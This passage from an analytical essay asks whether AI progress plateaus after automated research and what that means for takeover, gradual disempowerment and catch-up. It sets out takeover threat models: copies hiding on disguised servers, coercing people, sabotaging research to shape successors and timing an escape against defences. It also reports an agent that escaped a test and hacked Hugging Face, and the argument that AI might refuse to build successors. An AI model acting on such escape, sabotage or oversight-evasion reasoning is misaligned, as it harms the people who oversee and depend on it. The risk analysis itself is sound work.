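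If METR is right, most of the extra labour is already going into overcoming bottlenecks and harder problems. Cotra infers from the doubling that software must be improving two to three times as fast as before, since it is only one source of AI progress. If experiments and labour matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour. By now it perhaps takes ten times as much, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Labour then has to keep growing faster than before just to maintain the new pace.

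Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to agree. But the match may be a coincidence, as METR (2026) had earlier criticised similar evidence in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, citing a small sample, coarse answer options and earlier research in which people judged such questions badly.

The doubling is evidence against the most severe compute limits. Forethought calculates that a two- to threefold speed-up in software requires a σ of at least about 0.5 to 0.6. Davidson also thinks the result rules out some economists' strong bottleneck views, but he leaves open a limit that takes effect somewhat later. If σ is 0.71, for example, the cap would be about six times the old pace, and Anthropic might be only one or two doublings away from it.

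Forecasters had mostly expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

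### Benchmarks against everyday research

METR's tests of public models show rapid progress. Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of tasks that models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such results are weak evidence about real research. Naam compares forecasts based on METR's work with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. In one extrapolation, the best models of September 2026 complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the gaps are still 33-fold and 41-fold.

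Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's own 27-hour figure is for tasks that models complete only half the time, so a forecast of nearly 27 hours at 80 percent reliability goes well beyond what METR measured. The gap between benchmarks and real research also appears smaller at lower reliability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours, which suggests a gap of around tenfold at the 50 percent level.

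Naam's critics have raised three further objections. The benchmark index behind the extrapolation may be a poor guide to task length. Anthropic, which has published much less data, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. And some of the tasks that staff give to AI may be impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal at 80 percent reliability, because a model would have to succeed at 89 percent of the remaining tasks if one in ten were impossible, and at all of them if one in five were. AI may still do worse at real research than at benchmarks, but together these objections make the 133-fold figure a poor measure of the difference.

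The trend in AI ability is more relevant to a plateau than the gap between measured and real-world ability. If real-world ability were a hundred times lower but doubled at the same rate, it would reach any given level about two years later. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. In Tadepalli's central case, AI would learn research tasks too slowly for an explosion only if the doubling time rose from about four months to more than 15. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish whether the doubling time has risen that far.

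The slower growth would fit Lambert's argument in *Lossy self-improvement* that agents are good at improving a single metric but contribute less to combining ideas into a system. OpenAI's results are similarly uneven. Udinmwen reports that its agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models. Newsroom America reported that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's tests of judgment. Developers train models mainly on work that a computer can check, but a choice of research direction is hard to check and takes a long time to show results.

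*TasteVal* suggests that some research judgment is nonetheless improving quickly. The difference may be that its tasks came with a goal, so the model only had to decide how to reach it, not whether it was worth reaching. If so, people will keep choosing the goals for longer, and progress will slow whenever that becomes the bottleneck. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that people at the company still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind the growth in its code and experiments. But it also says it already has an automated research intern and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, so it evidently expects people's share of the work to shrink.

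### How likely is each kind of plateau?

The ranges below are judgments, because there is no formula for combining this evidence. They apply to the years after AI takes over most AI research. If Lambert and Naam are right about the remaining human tasks, AI will reach that point later than the benchmarks suggest.

There is perhaps a 40 to 65 percent chance of a year with more than three years' worth of progress. Anthropic's acceleration raises this estimate from its 2025 level, while the unresolved question of experimental compute lowers it. More than ten years' worth in one year looks much less likely, at 10 to 30 percent, because it requires high returns that last a long time before declining.

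That leaves a 70 to 90 percent chance that self-improvement slows or reaches a speed limit before it gets that far. In most of these cases, AI would still improve faster than in 2025, at least for a while, and would keep improving afterwards as companies added chips. The most likely plateau is therefore temporary, and would follow a burst of rapid progress and begin with systems much more capable than today's.

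A long, nearly flat plateau is less likely, at around 5 to 20 percent. The estimates of r and σ are weak evidence about whether one will happen, because new chips could keep progress going even if software stopped accelerating. Such a plateau would require a lasting shortage of chips, power or money, or a political decision to stop. A permanent ceiling near human level is even less likely, at under 5 percent. AI already exceeds human experts in parts of mathematics and in choosing some experiments, and there is no evidence of a barrier just above that level.

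## Takeover risk from systems that have stopped improving

A plateau would most likely begin with systems much more capable than today's, and the end of rapid progress would not make them safe. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize lasting control against people's will. A takeover might not require an intelligence explosion, though many accounts involve one. AI systems of roughly human ability might overpower people without improving further if they were numerous enough, worked fast enough and acted together.

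### Takeover by numbers

Holden Karnofsky made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky leaves aside why AI systems might turn on people and considers only whether they could win. Suppose an AI system can do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer, and no more. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so the company that trained it already has enough chips to run a vast number of copies. Karnofsky works out how many from rough estimates:

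- Training takes 10³⁰ calculations in total.
- One copy working at human speed takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second.
- The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years.

That computing power is enough to run about 300 million copies of the system for a year each. The copies would outnumber the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one and equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. They could also grow into the billions by earning money, renting more chips and finding more efficient ways to run.

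The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. If each needed a hundred times as much, perhaps because it reasons at length before it acts, the same chips would run only 3 million. Amodei's more recent estimate, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, has fewer but faster copies. He expects the chips that train a powerful model around 2027 to be able to run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies would then do the work of 10 million to 100 million people.

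The same reasoning applies within one company. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which supports a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, defines a "superhuman coder" by what a company could run on 5 percent of its computing power. It could run 30 agents for every human research engineer, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Suppose AI could do all of a researcher's work at that ratio and speed, and a company used it to replace 1,000 researchers:

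1,000 × 30 × 30 = 900,000

The company would have the equivalent of 900,000 researchers, even if no copy were more able than the people it replaced. If the work could be divided perfectly, a project that took the original team a year would take less than ten hours. The number could keep rising during a plateau. If running costs fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same budget would pay for more than 900 million researcher-equivalents after five years.

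### What limits the copies

Higher speed shortens every step of a project, including those that must be done in order. Extra copies help only where the work can be split. If λ is 0.6, as in the earlier examples, 30 times as many researchers make research only about 7.7 times faster. With the 30-fold speed as well, the company's research is about 230 times faster, not 900 times, and the year-long project takes about a day and a half.

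Large numbers of agents may also be a poor substitute for ability. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mainly solve problems faster, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks quickly and may disappear. As evidence that more AI activity yields little extra work, Naam notes that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. But experiments need chips as well as labour, so this is weaker evidence about hacking, fraud or persuasion, which need few experiments. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents, may be a counterexample.

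Copies also need somewhere to run, and people can switch off a data centre. Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to look for a "headquarters", meaning property where they could operate safely. They might pay or threaten people to rent servers for them, or fake records so that a company's servers appeared to be doing the company's work while running the AI. Each of these steps risks discovery. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, points out in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that leading companies also control most of the suitable chips. An escaped system could take over only a limited number of the remaining chips before someone noticed.

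Until robots are common, AI systems also need people to run power stations, repair servers and make chips, so killing most of humanity would cut off the power and hardware they run on. They could still use threats to keep some people working for them. Lifland describes a scenario in which an AI releases a biological weapon and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it.

The argument's weakest assumption is that the copies would act together. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky, questions whether anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or find enough for them to do. It still treats a takeover as plausible, on the view that one would not require such numbers. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, describes how AI systems could organise without a government. They could vote online, pool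 money in cryptocurrencies and punish defectors with cyberattacks, or fight a loosely organised guerrilla war in a weak state. But organising on this scale requires a lot of communication, which people could monitor.

Having many AI developers helps only if their systems would not side with one another. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies offers no protection if the AI systems on every side prefer a common cause to their owners' interests. Copies of one model might well share a cause, since they come from the same training, but it is much less clear that models from rival companies would.

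Defenders can use AI too. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. The company shut the intruder out after two days, but OpenAI did not confirm that its models were responsible until ten days after the break-in, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. These models were looking for the answers to a test, and a system trying to stay hidden would probably have been harder to catch.

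### A century of technology in a decade

Other technology could advance quickly even if AI itself improved slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in ten years, even without a software feedback loop. The ten years begin soon after AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers combined. Their conservative scenario makes these assumptions about the decade:

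- Training runs stop growing because of limits on electrical power.
- Algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, or about 10,000 times over the decade.
- The supply of chips for running AI doubles each year, or grows about 1,000-fold over the decade.

Together, these multiply AI research effort fivefold a year, or by about 10 million over a decade. To estimate how much effort is needed to make technology progress ten times faster for a decade, MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the law of motion that describes AI software to technology as a whole, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Historically, research effort has grown by about 4 percent a year, which in this model makes technology improve by 1.25 percent a year. Making progress ten times faster takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much effort. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, effort must then grow by 40 percent a year to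 maintain that pace, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase needed is therefore about 620-fold. The 10 million-fold increase is far larger, and in the model it produces over 300 years' worth of progress.

Research also needs experiments and equipment, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in thinking to about 10,000-fold. They give thinking a 70 percent weight in research and physical inputs 30 percent. They also set σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, at 1, which means enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If σ were 0.5 and physical inputs stayed fixed, even unlimited thinking could raise research effort only 3.3-fold, and technology would advance about 2.5 times as fast as usual. They argue that AI could reduce the need for physical inputs by designing experiments with extreme care and replacing some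 of them with simulations. Mathematics and computer science could also advance quickly even if other fields lagged.

Splitting the work among more researchers is at least as serious a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a model in which each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same amount to the pace of progress. In that model, 10 million times as much effort would make progress only about 13 times as fast as usual, even if ideas never got harder to find. They acknowledge that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear. Epoch AI also considers the usual evidence incomplete, especially for predicting when such an explosion would happen, because it leaves out how quickly people get better at using large amounts of research effort at once. A century of progress in a decade is therefore plausible but far from certain.

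Algorithms become 10,000 times as efficient in the conservative scenario, so it is also not a full plateau. If algorithms stopped improving and only the supply of chips kept doubling, AI research effort would grow about 1,000-fold. The same equations, with a fixed stock of laboratories and σ at 1, would then give roughly 50 years' worth of progress in the decade.

Technological progress would matter for takeover risk even if AI systems stopped improving, because they would have better tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect new biological weapons, drone swarms and capable robots, which would make AI less dependent on human workers. People would also have less time for important decisions. If the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Some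 of the new technology would be defensive, but institutions would still need time to adopt it.

### Waiting or acting early

Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to behave well most of the time, like rebels before a revolution, while people give them more to do. Waiting is risky for such a system during an intelligence explosion, because a stronger model may replace it within months. In the AI 2027 scenario, the misaligned system stays inside its company and sabotages research so that the next model adopts its aims. According to Lifland, it stays because the company has the chips and because managers, and later officials, would let it make a growing share of their decisions. A system that could not pass on its aims would have the strongest reason to escape early, because a model with different aims might replace it if it waited.

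If no stronger successor is coming, the system is under less pressure to act. But whether it gains from waiting also depends on how quickly defences improve. Suppose that an attempt today has a 5 percent chance of success. The invented figures below show when waiting a year would be better:

| Situation | Chance of lasting the year without being caught or replaced | Chance of success after a year | Overall chance if it waits |
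|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion, with a successor due | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Plateau, with defences standing still | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Plateau, with defences improving | 70% | 4% | 2.8% |

A misaligned system does better by waiting than by acting now only in the second case. In the third, it can survive longer than it would in an explosion, but its chances of taking over are falling, so they are best now. This makes the start of a plateau especially dangerous. After a burst of rapid progress, defences would still be the ones built when systems were weaker, and a misaligned system could expect them to improve. If an immediate attempt were almost certain to fail, however, the system might still do better to cooperate.

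A system may still face replacement during a plateau, because companies could retrain it or switch to a cheaper system of equal ability. If it expected the stall to end, it would again have reason to act before a stronger successor arrived. Escape would also become more attractive in one respect, because an escaped copy would no longer fall behind the companies' models. But those models would be just as capable as the copy and could help find it.

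Goldstein uses a model from the study of war to explain why changes in power are dangerous. Suppose people and AI are in conflict over resources worth 100, AI has a 30 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. AI can expect 20 from a war and people can expect 60, so both sides prefer any deal that gives AI between 20 and 40 to war. But if AI's chance of winning will rise to 60 percent next year, AI will then expect 50 from a war and reject anything less. So people cannot rely on today's deal, and they may prefer to fight now while they can still expect 60.

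For this reason Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capabilities. A plateau has a similar effect, and it also gives people time to measure what AI can do, which reduces the risk that the two sides go to war over a disagreement about who would win. But the balance of power can shift even if AI gets no smarter. More copies and robots would strengthen AI, while better security would strengthen people and could give AI a reason to strike first. The model also applies only to systems with roughly human-level power. A system far above that level might have so little to lose from a conflict that it had no reason to bargain.

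### Would AI refuse to build its successor?

AI systems might cause a plateau themselves by choosing not to self-improve. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that a stronger AI would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons it would threaten people. A highly capable system can have almost any goal, and most goals give it reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down. Its builder therefore needs to give it the right goals, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

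An AI might try to pass its goals to its successor by training it the way people trained the AI. Salib imagines a system that was rewarded in training for making paper clips. It learned to make them by bending metal and came to value the bending itself. It then trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting metal is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips but is a dangerous failure by the first system's values. The first system can't just copy its goals into the successor, because they are spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

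Salib concludes that AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it learns to recognise this danger, improve itself and align a successor. Most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment, so AI will probably gain the three abilities in that order. It would then stop at roughly human level until it could improve itself safely, which would give people a chance to solve alignment first.

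Evidence since 2024 counts against this prediction. Salib noted that GPT-4 could already explain the danger, yet its successors now do much of the work of improving AI. Recognising a danger evidently does not make a system avoid it. Today's models may lack goals stable enough to be worth protecting, in which case the argument could still apply to later systems.

The argument also requires that a refusal would stop the company from building the successor. If the company would build it anyway, a system that refuses only loses its influence over the result. It would do better to help and steer the successor's goals, as the system in AI 2027 does. Salib suggests that AI systems might instead obstruct human researchers by corrupting their data, adding bugs or producing false results. They might cooperate more easily than people because they could inspect one another's code and because only a few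 of them could improve AI. But companies now run large numbers of agents on AI research, so a successful refusal would need far more participants.

An AI could also gain power by running more copies of itself, without training a successor. Salib thinks this may be unsafe for the AI too. If each copy cares only about what it makes itself, the copies are rivals. But rivals would struggle to unite against people, which would weaken the argument that many copies could overpower them. If the copies share a goal, they can cooperate to seize power as well as to hold back progress. So a plateau that AI systems had agreed on among themselves would not be good evidence that a takeover is unlikely.

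If AI does most of the research, a plateau caused by deliberate sabotage could be hard to recognise because it may look as if good ideas are running out. People might then respond to the apparent technical limit by giving more work to the systems deceiving them.

### How the danger changes without an explosion

Without an explosion, a developer or its AI could not suddenly gain an overwhelming lead. Lifland considers a two-month lead very large during a fast takeoff, partly because better AI makes each chip more valuable and could let the leader buy chips from its rivals. On a plateau, rivals have time to catch up, and several systems of similar ability could monitor one another. But a government could still help a favoured company crush the others, and this protection also fails if the competing systems share hostile aims.

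Defences would no longer become obsolete within weeks. Monitoring that worked against this year's best model would still have some value against next year's. If AI sped up other technologies, defenders would still have to keep adapting, but more often to new tools than to smarter opponents.

AI systems that have stopped improving could still launch a sudden, coordinated attack. Karnofsky notes that revolutions can quickly turn from quiet to violent once people see a chance to succeed together. AI systems already working in companies, governments and armed forces could do the same, and a longer plateau would put more of them in such positions. People might also lose influence gradually, without any attack.

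The risk also depends on how high the plateau is. If AI stopped well above human level, it might still be able to manipulate people, break into computer systems and plan a takeover that nobody could detect. Even a small number of copies could then be dangerous, and the plateau would only limit how much worse the danger became.

Running only a few copies would not be enough either. Karnofsky warns that one escaped system could rent or steal the unused computing power and use it to multiply. At first, there might be too few suitable chips outside the leading companies for this to work, but that would change as the system became cheaper to run.

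## Gradual loss of human influence during a long plateau

People could lose control of their future even if no AI system attacks them, escapes or wants power. Companies, governments and ordinary users might hand over work and decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until people had little say over the institutions they live under. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction. This gradual loss doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and a long plateau would allow decades for it to happen.

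### Institutions that no longer need people

Economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well today, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the less visible fact that these institutions cannot run without people matters more. Wages make up about 60 percent of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Cafés sell the coffee people want because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work.

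If AI does people's work more cheaply, the money goes to whoever owns the AI. Companies would have strong reasons to switch, since AI can work without rest, copies cost little, and most employment taxes and rules don't apply to software. A company that required human review of every decision might lose to one that didn't. The shift can begin before AI can do a job, because people stop training for work they expect AI to take.

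Governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who needed skilled workers and willing armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, need their taxpayers less and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in a similar position. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer have to worry about officers and soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd.

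Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep such an ideology going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, the moody persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023, as a mild early example. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts entered later training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

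Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another can backfire. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. AI companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, and so win rules that make them even richer. Countries that limit AI to protect human influence may fall behind those that don't, so Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps.

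### Getting what is easy to measure

Institutions could also drift from human goals while people still nominally ran them. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that trial and error works well for goals that are quick to measure. People can use it to learn how to make Bob vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so persuasion improves faster than good advice.

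Christiano expects society to get more and more of what it measures. Police would reduce the number of complaints, eventually by suppressing them. Companies would raise profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Shareholders would grow richer on paper while their advisers manipulated them into thinking their money was changing the world.

The loss of human influence can get worse even if AI gets no smarter. Suppose a company scores possible policies on a measure that mixes real benefit with error, and adopts the one that scores highest. If benefit and error follow bell curves of equal width, half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. Testing 10,000 policies instead of 10 makes both halves about 2.5 times as large, so the company overestimates the benefit by more but still gains. The search does harm when the highest scores come mainly from policies that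 raise the score without bringing real benefit, such as hiding complaints. As running costs fell during a plateau, institutions could afford to test far more policies with the same models.

Christiano thinks people will cope for a while by noticing bad measures and replacing them. YouTube, for example, first recommended videos that attracted clicks and later changed its system to learn from viewers' feedback. He expects such repairs to fail once the whole system is too complex for people to understand. A plateau should postpone that point, because regulators would have years to learn the tricks of a fixed set of models, and Christiano says fast progress makes these problems worse. But the number of AI systems interacting with one another would keep growing, which would also make society harder to understand.

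### Competition between digital minds

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers what might happen after people had avoided the early disasters. It assumes that AI is somewhat kind, that experiments on weaker systems give useful warnings, and that defences stop any one system from suddenly racing ahead. But nobody has fully solved alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals. The post still predicts that most biological humans will die, or die out, within roughly 10 to 80 years, and it rests on five premises:

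- Digital minds are easy to copy and modify.
- At least one lineage of them is "grabby", meaning that it spreads and takes resources as fast as it can.
- The untapped resources of the solar system eventually run out.
- No single authority or coalition is in charge.
- Evolution then favours the lineages that take the most, and any kindness that costs them resources disappears.

AI systems can be copied without further progress in AI, and falling costs would allow more copies to run every year. Selection can also act on differences in the goals of modified copies, even if none are more capable than the original.

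A grabby lineage requires only variety and time to emerge. One company that trained an ordinary model to pursue growth above everything else might be enough to start one, but the lineage could take a long time to dominate. Suppose it starts with 1 percent of the world's capital, which earns 10 percent a year. If the lineage reinvests all of its earnings while everyone else spends two-fifths of theirs, it would own half of the total after about 124 years. If capital earned 100 percent a year, this would take about 21 years.

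The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as people now use, so people and machines would have to double their energy use about 44 times to use all of it. Doing that within 80 years would require a doubling every 22 months. At 3 percent growth a year, it would take about a thousand years. Scarcity could arrive much sooner on Earth, where AI businesses might outbid people for land and electricity.

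The absence of any authority is a political assumption. A plateau makes enforcement easier because no lineage can outgrow the enforcers by improving itself, but it also makes enforcement harder as cheaper AI brings in more actors. One commenter adds that if defenders can hold a region against any attacker, humans could survive there even after losing the competition for the rest of the universe.

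The "few decades" in the post's title depends on superintelligent speed. The post assumes events will happen hundreds or thousands of times faster than people are used to, so a coalition that waited a year before acting might already be too late. Systems on a plateau could think quickly too, but their power stations and factories would still take time to build. The pressure towards grabbiness would remain, but the outcome the post describes would probably take a century or more, unless robots made industry grow explosively.

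### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study the effects of AI on society, expect even powerful AI to spread slowly. They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, and that many steps separate a new model from its effects. Companies have to build products, users have to learn them, and organisations and laws have to change. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the clear drawbacks of not modernising it. Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improvement would not remove these barriers, because the barriers are outside the AI. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly.

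Slow adoption is a weaker defence against gradual disempowerment than against an explosion. If AI takes 30 years to spread through the economy, a 30-year plateau is long enough. Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to predict what comes after the period they describe. Their stronger point is that people can refuse AI or set conditions at every step. But the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe consists of such choices, with people adopting AI because their competitors already have.

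Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *Extreme power concentration* cites a UK government study in which AI models were more persuasive than expert canvassers in ordinary chats. Changing someone's opinion is easier than getting them to act against their own interests, so the prediction could still be right, but relying on it is risky.

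### Capital, votes and advice

People who lose their jobs to AI may still own part of what replaces them, and automation need not make workers poorer. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, labour's share of income is above the level that would maximise wages. New technology that lowered labour's share could therefore raise wages.

Capital protects people's income better than their influence. Suppose a household earns 10 percent a year on its savings and spends two-fifths of that, while AI companies earn the same return and reinvest all of it. After 19 years the household is about three times as rich, but its wealth relative to the companies has halved. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and reserve "absolute disempowerment" for when people struggle to meet basic needs. They also cite Beren Millidge's example of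 the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Most people would start from a much weaker position because, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out, everyone has a brain to work with, but a small number of people own most of the capital.

Voters could respond by taxing AI's owners and sharing the proceeds. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) presents a model in which automation raises total consumption, but poor workers whose jobs it threatens are protected only if ownership is broad or the government transfers money to them. A tax high enough to stop automation would cut consumption by 15 percent and capital by 39 percent in the model's high-growth case, so voters would have good reason to prefer redistribution.

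Votes only help while those in power have to respect them. According to Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks elections, laws and the right to strike could formally survive but stop restraining an elite with a vast AI workforce. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and urges governments to adopt it before they lose their incentive to serve citizens.

AI could also help people defend their interests, for instance by explaining complicated laws or negotiating on their behalf. This is more likely to work during a plateau, because citizens could eventually get advisers as capable as those of any company or ministry, although a company could still run far more copies. Good advice also cannot restore the bargaining power of people whose work nobody needs, but it might help them organise before they lose that power.

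### Would people notice and turn back?

Slow harm gives people time to object. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Their imagined society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies organise, fight over new technology and sometimes reverse course. Jedlička adds that people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as AI itself, could cause some of the most serious upheaval. Local campaigns have already stopped some data centres. But opposition can fail. Christiano expects that populist reforms may be badly aimed and that countries that slow down will fall behind those that do not.

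*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every means of getting it back. On this definition, AI could do most of the world's work for years without the loss being permanent. It would become permanent later, perhaps when people could no longer run essential services themselves and no army needed human soldiers.

There is little sign yet that this process has gone far. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the evidence is mixed on whether job losses from AI are visible in economy-wide data. But stable employment figures may give little warning. In the model from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), steadily improving AI can replace workers either gradually or suddenly. If companies mix people and AI, the human share shrinks gradually. If all-human companies compete with all-AI ones, the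 human companies can survive until AI production becomes cheaper and then disappear together. Falling costs of running AI could trigger such a collapse during a plateau.

The most direct evidence is about individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the reasons are unclear.

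Users also gave these conversations more approval than average. The study mostly measured the potential for harm and provides little evidence about whole institutions, but the ratings closely fit Christiano's argument. A company that trains its models to win approval may teach them to take over users' judgment, and this could continue even if the models never became more capable.

### How height and length change the risk

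A lower ceiling on AI capability helps because people keep their bargaining power as long as something essential requires them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before AI can do every task. If AI stopped improving before the collapse, the people doing the remaining work could be better paid than today, and their strikes would still be disruptive. That work might be largely physical, since physical labor may take longer to automate than mental work. But AI that had stopped improving could still design better robots, so automation could continue.

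Kulveit and colleagues quote a much bleaker forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees about a 50 percent chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. Critch places most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. This outcome would require industries that can sustain themselves without people, and a low ceiling on AI capabilities could delay them for a long time.

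If AI stayed near its present uneven level, even a plateau of several decades would be more likely to increase inequality and make governments less responsive than to disempower people permanently. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, a plateau that long seems more likely than not to cause a serious loss of human influence unless governments deliberately prevent it. Extinction would be much less likely. A plateau of two or three years would probably be too short for institutions to stop needing people at either level of capability, though people could make commitments in that time that are hard to undo.

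A longer plateau gives people more time to respond, but that time is most useful while they can still exert pressure by withholding their work or cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and AI's role in courts and security forces. Increases in these measures could reveal a loss of influence that rising incomes would otherwise hide.

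## Catch-up, misuse and concentration of power

People can also lose influence to other people who have better AI. A group far ahead of the rest may be able to overpower them. If thousands of groups have equally strong systems, some will use them for crime or terrorism. The growth path affects both dangers because it determines how far ahead the leader is and how long the lead lasts.

### Why a plateau lets followers catch up

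As chips and algorithms improve, training an AI model of a given ability gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given level of ability, from a performance effect, in which each developer gets more ability for the same money. For example, training a program to reach 93 percent accuracy on a standard image test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then a student could afford that accuracy, while a large company could spend its old budget on something better. An earlier paper, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), drew the same distinction for training data.

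While AI keeps improving, the leader has moved ahead by the time followers reach its old position. At a ceiling, the performance effect fades because greater efficiency no longer improves the best model. The access effect continues because greater efficiency still helps more developers match that model, so followers close the gap. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody can now gain much of a lead in that field.

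The earlier worked example of a software explosion shows how a lead could grow and then shrink. In the version where returns start at 1.2, software improves about 4-million-fold in a year and then slows sharply. Suppose a rival has the same number of chips and follows the same path exactly four months later:

| Months since the leader automated its research | Leader's software efficiency relative to the rival's |
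|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 2,900 times |
| 6 | 1,400 times |
| 12 | 10 times |
| 24 | 1.7 times |
| 36 | 1.2 times |

The rival is always four months behind. At month 4, that delay leaves it more than 11 software doublings behind, but after three years the gap is less than a third of a doubling.

Real rivals could do better than this by hiring the leader's staff, copying its methods or stealing its model. They could also do worse. Pilz and colleagues point out that a leader can use early profits and locked-in customers to stay dominant after losing its technical advantage. In contests with a single winner, such as high-speed trading or a lawsuit, whoever has even a slightly better model may take most of the rewards.

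### How far behind followers are today

Followers are now months behind the best public models. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. The larger estimate is probably more accurate because developers can't train for questions they have never seen.

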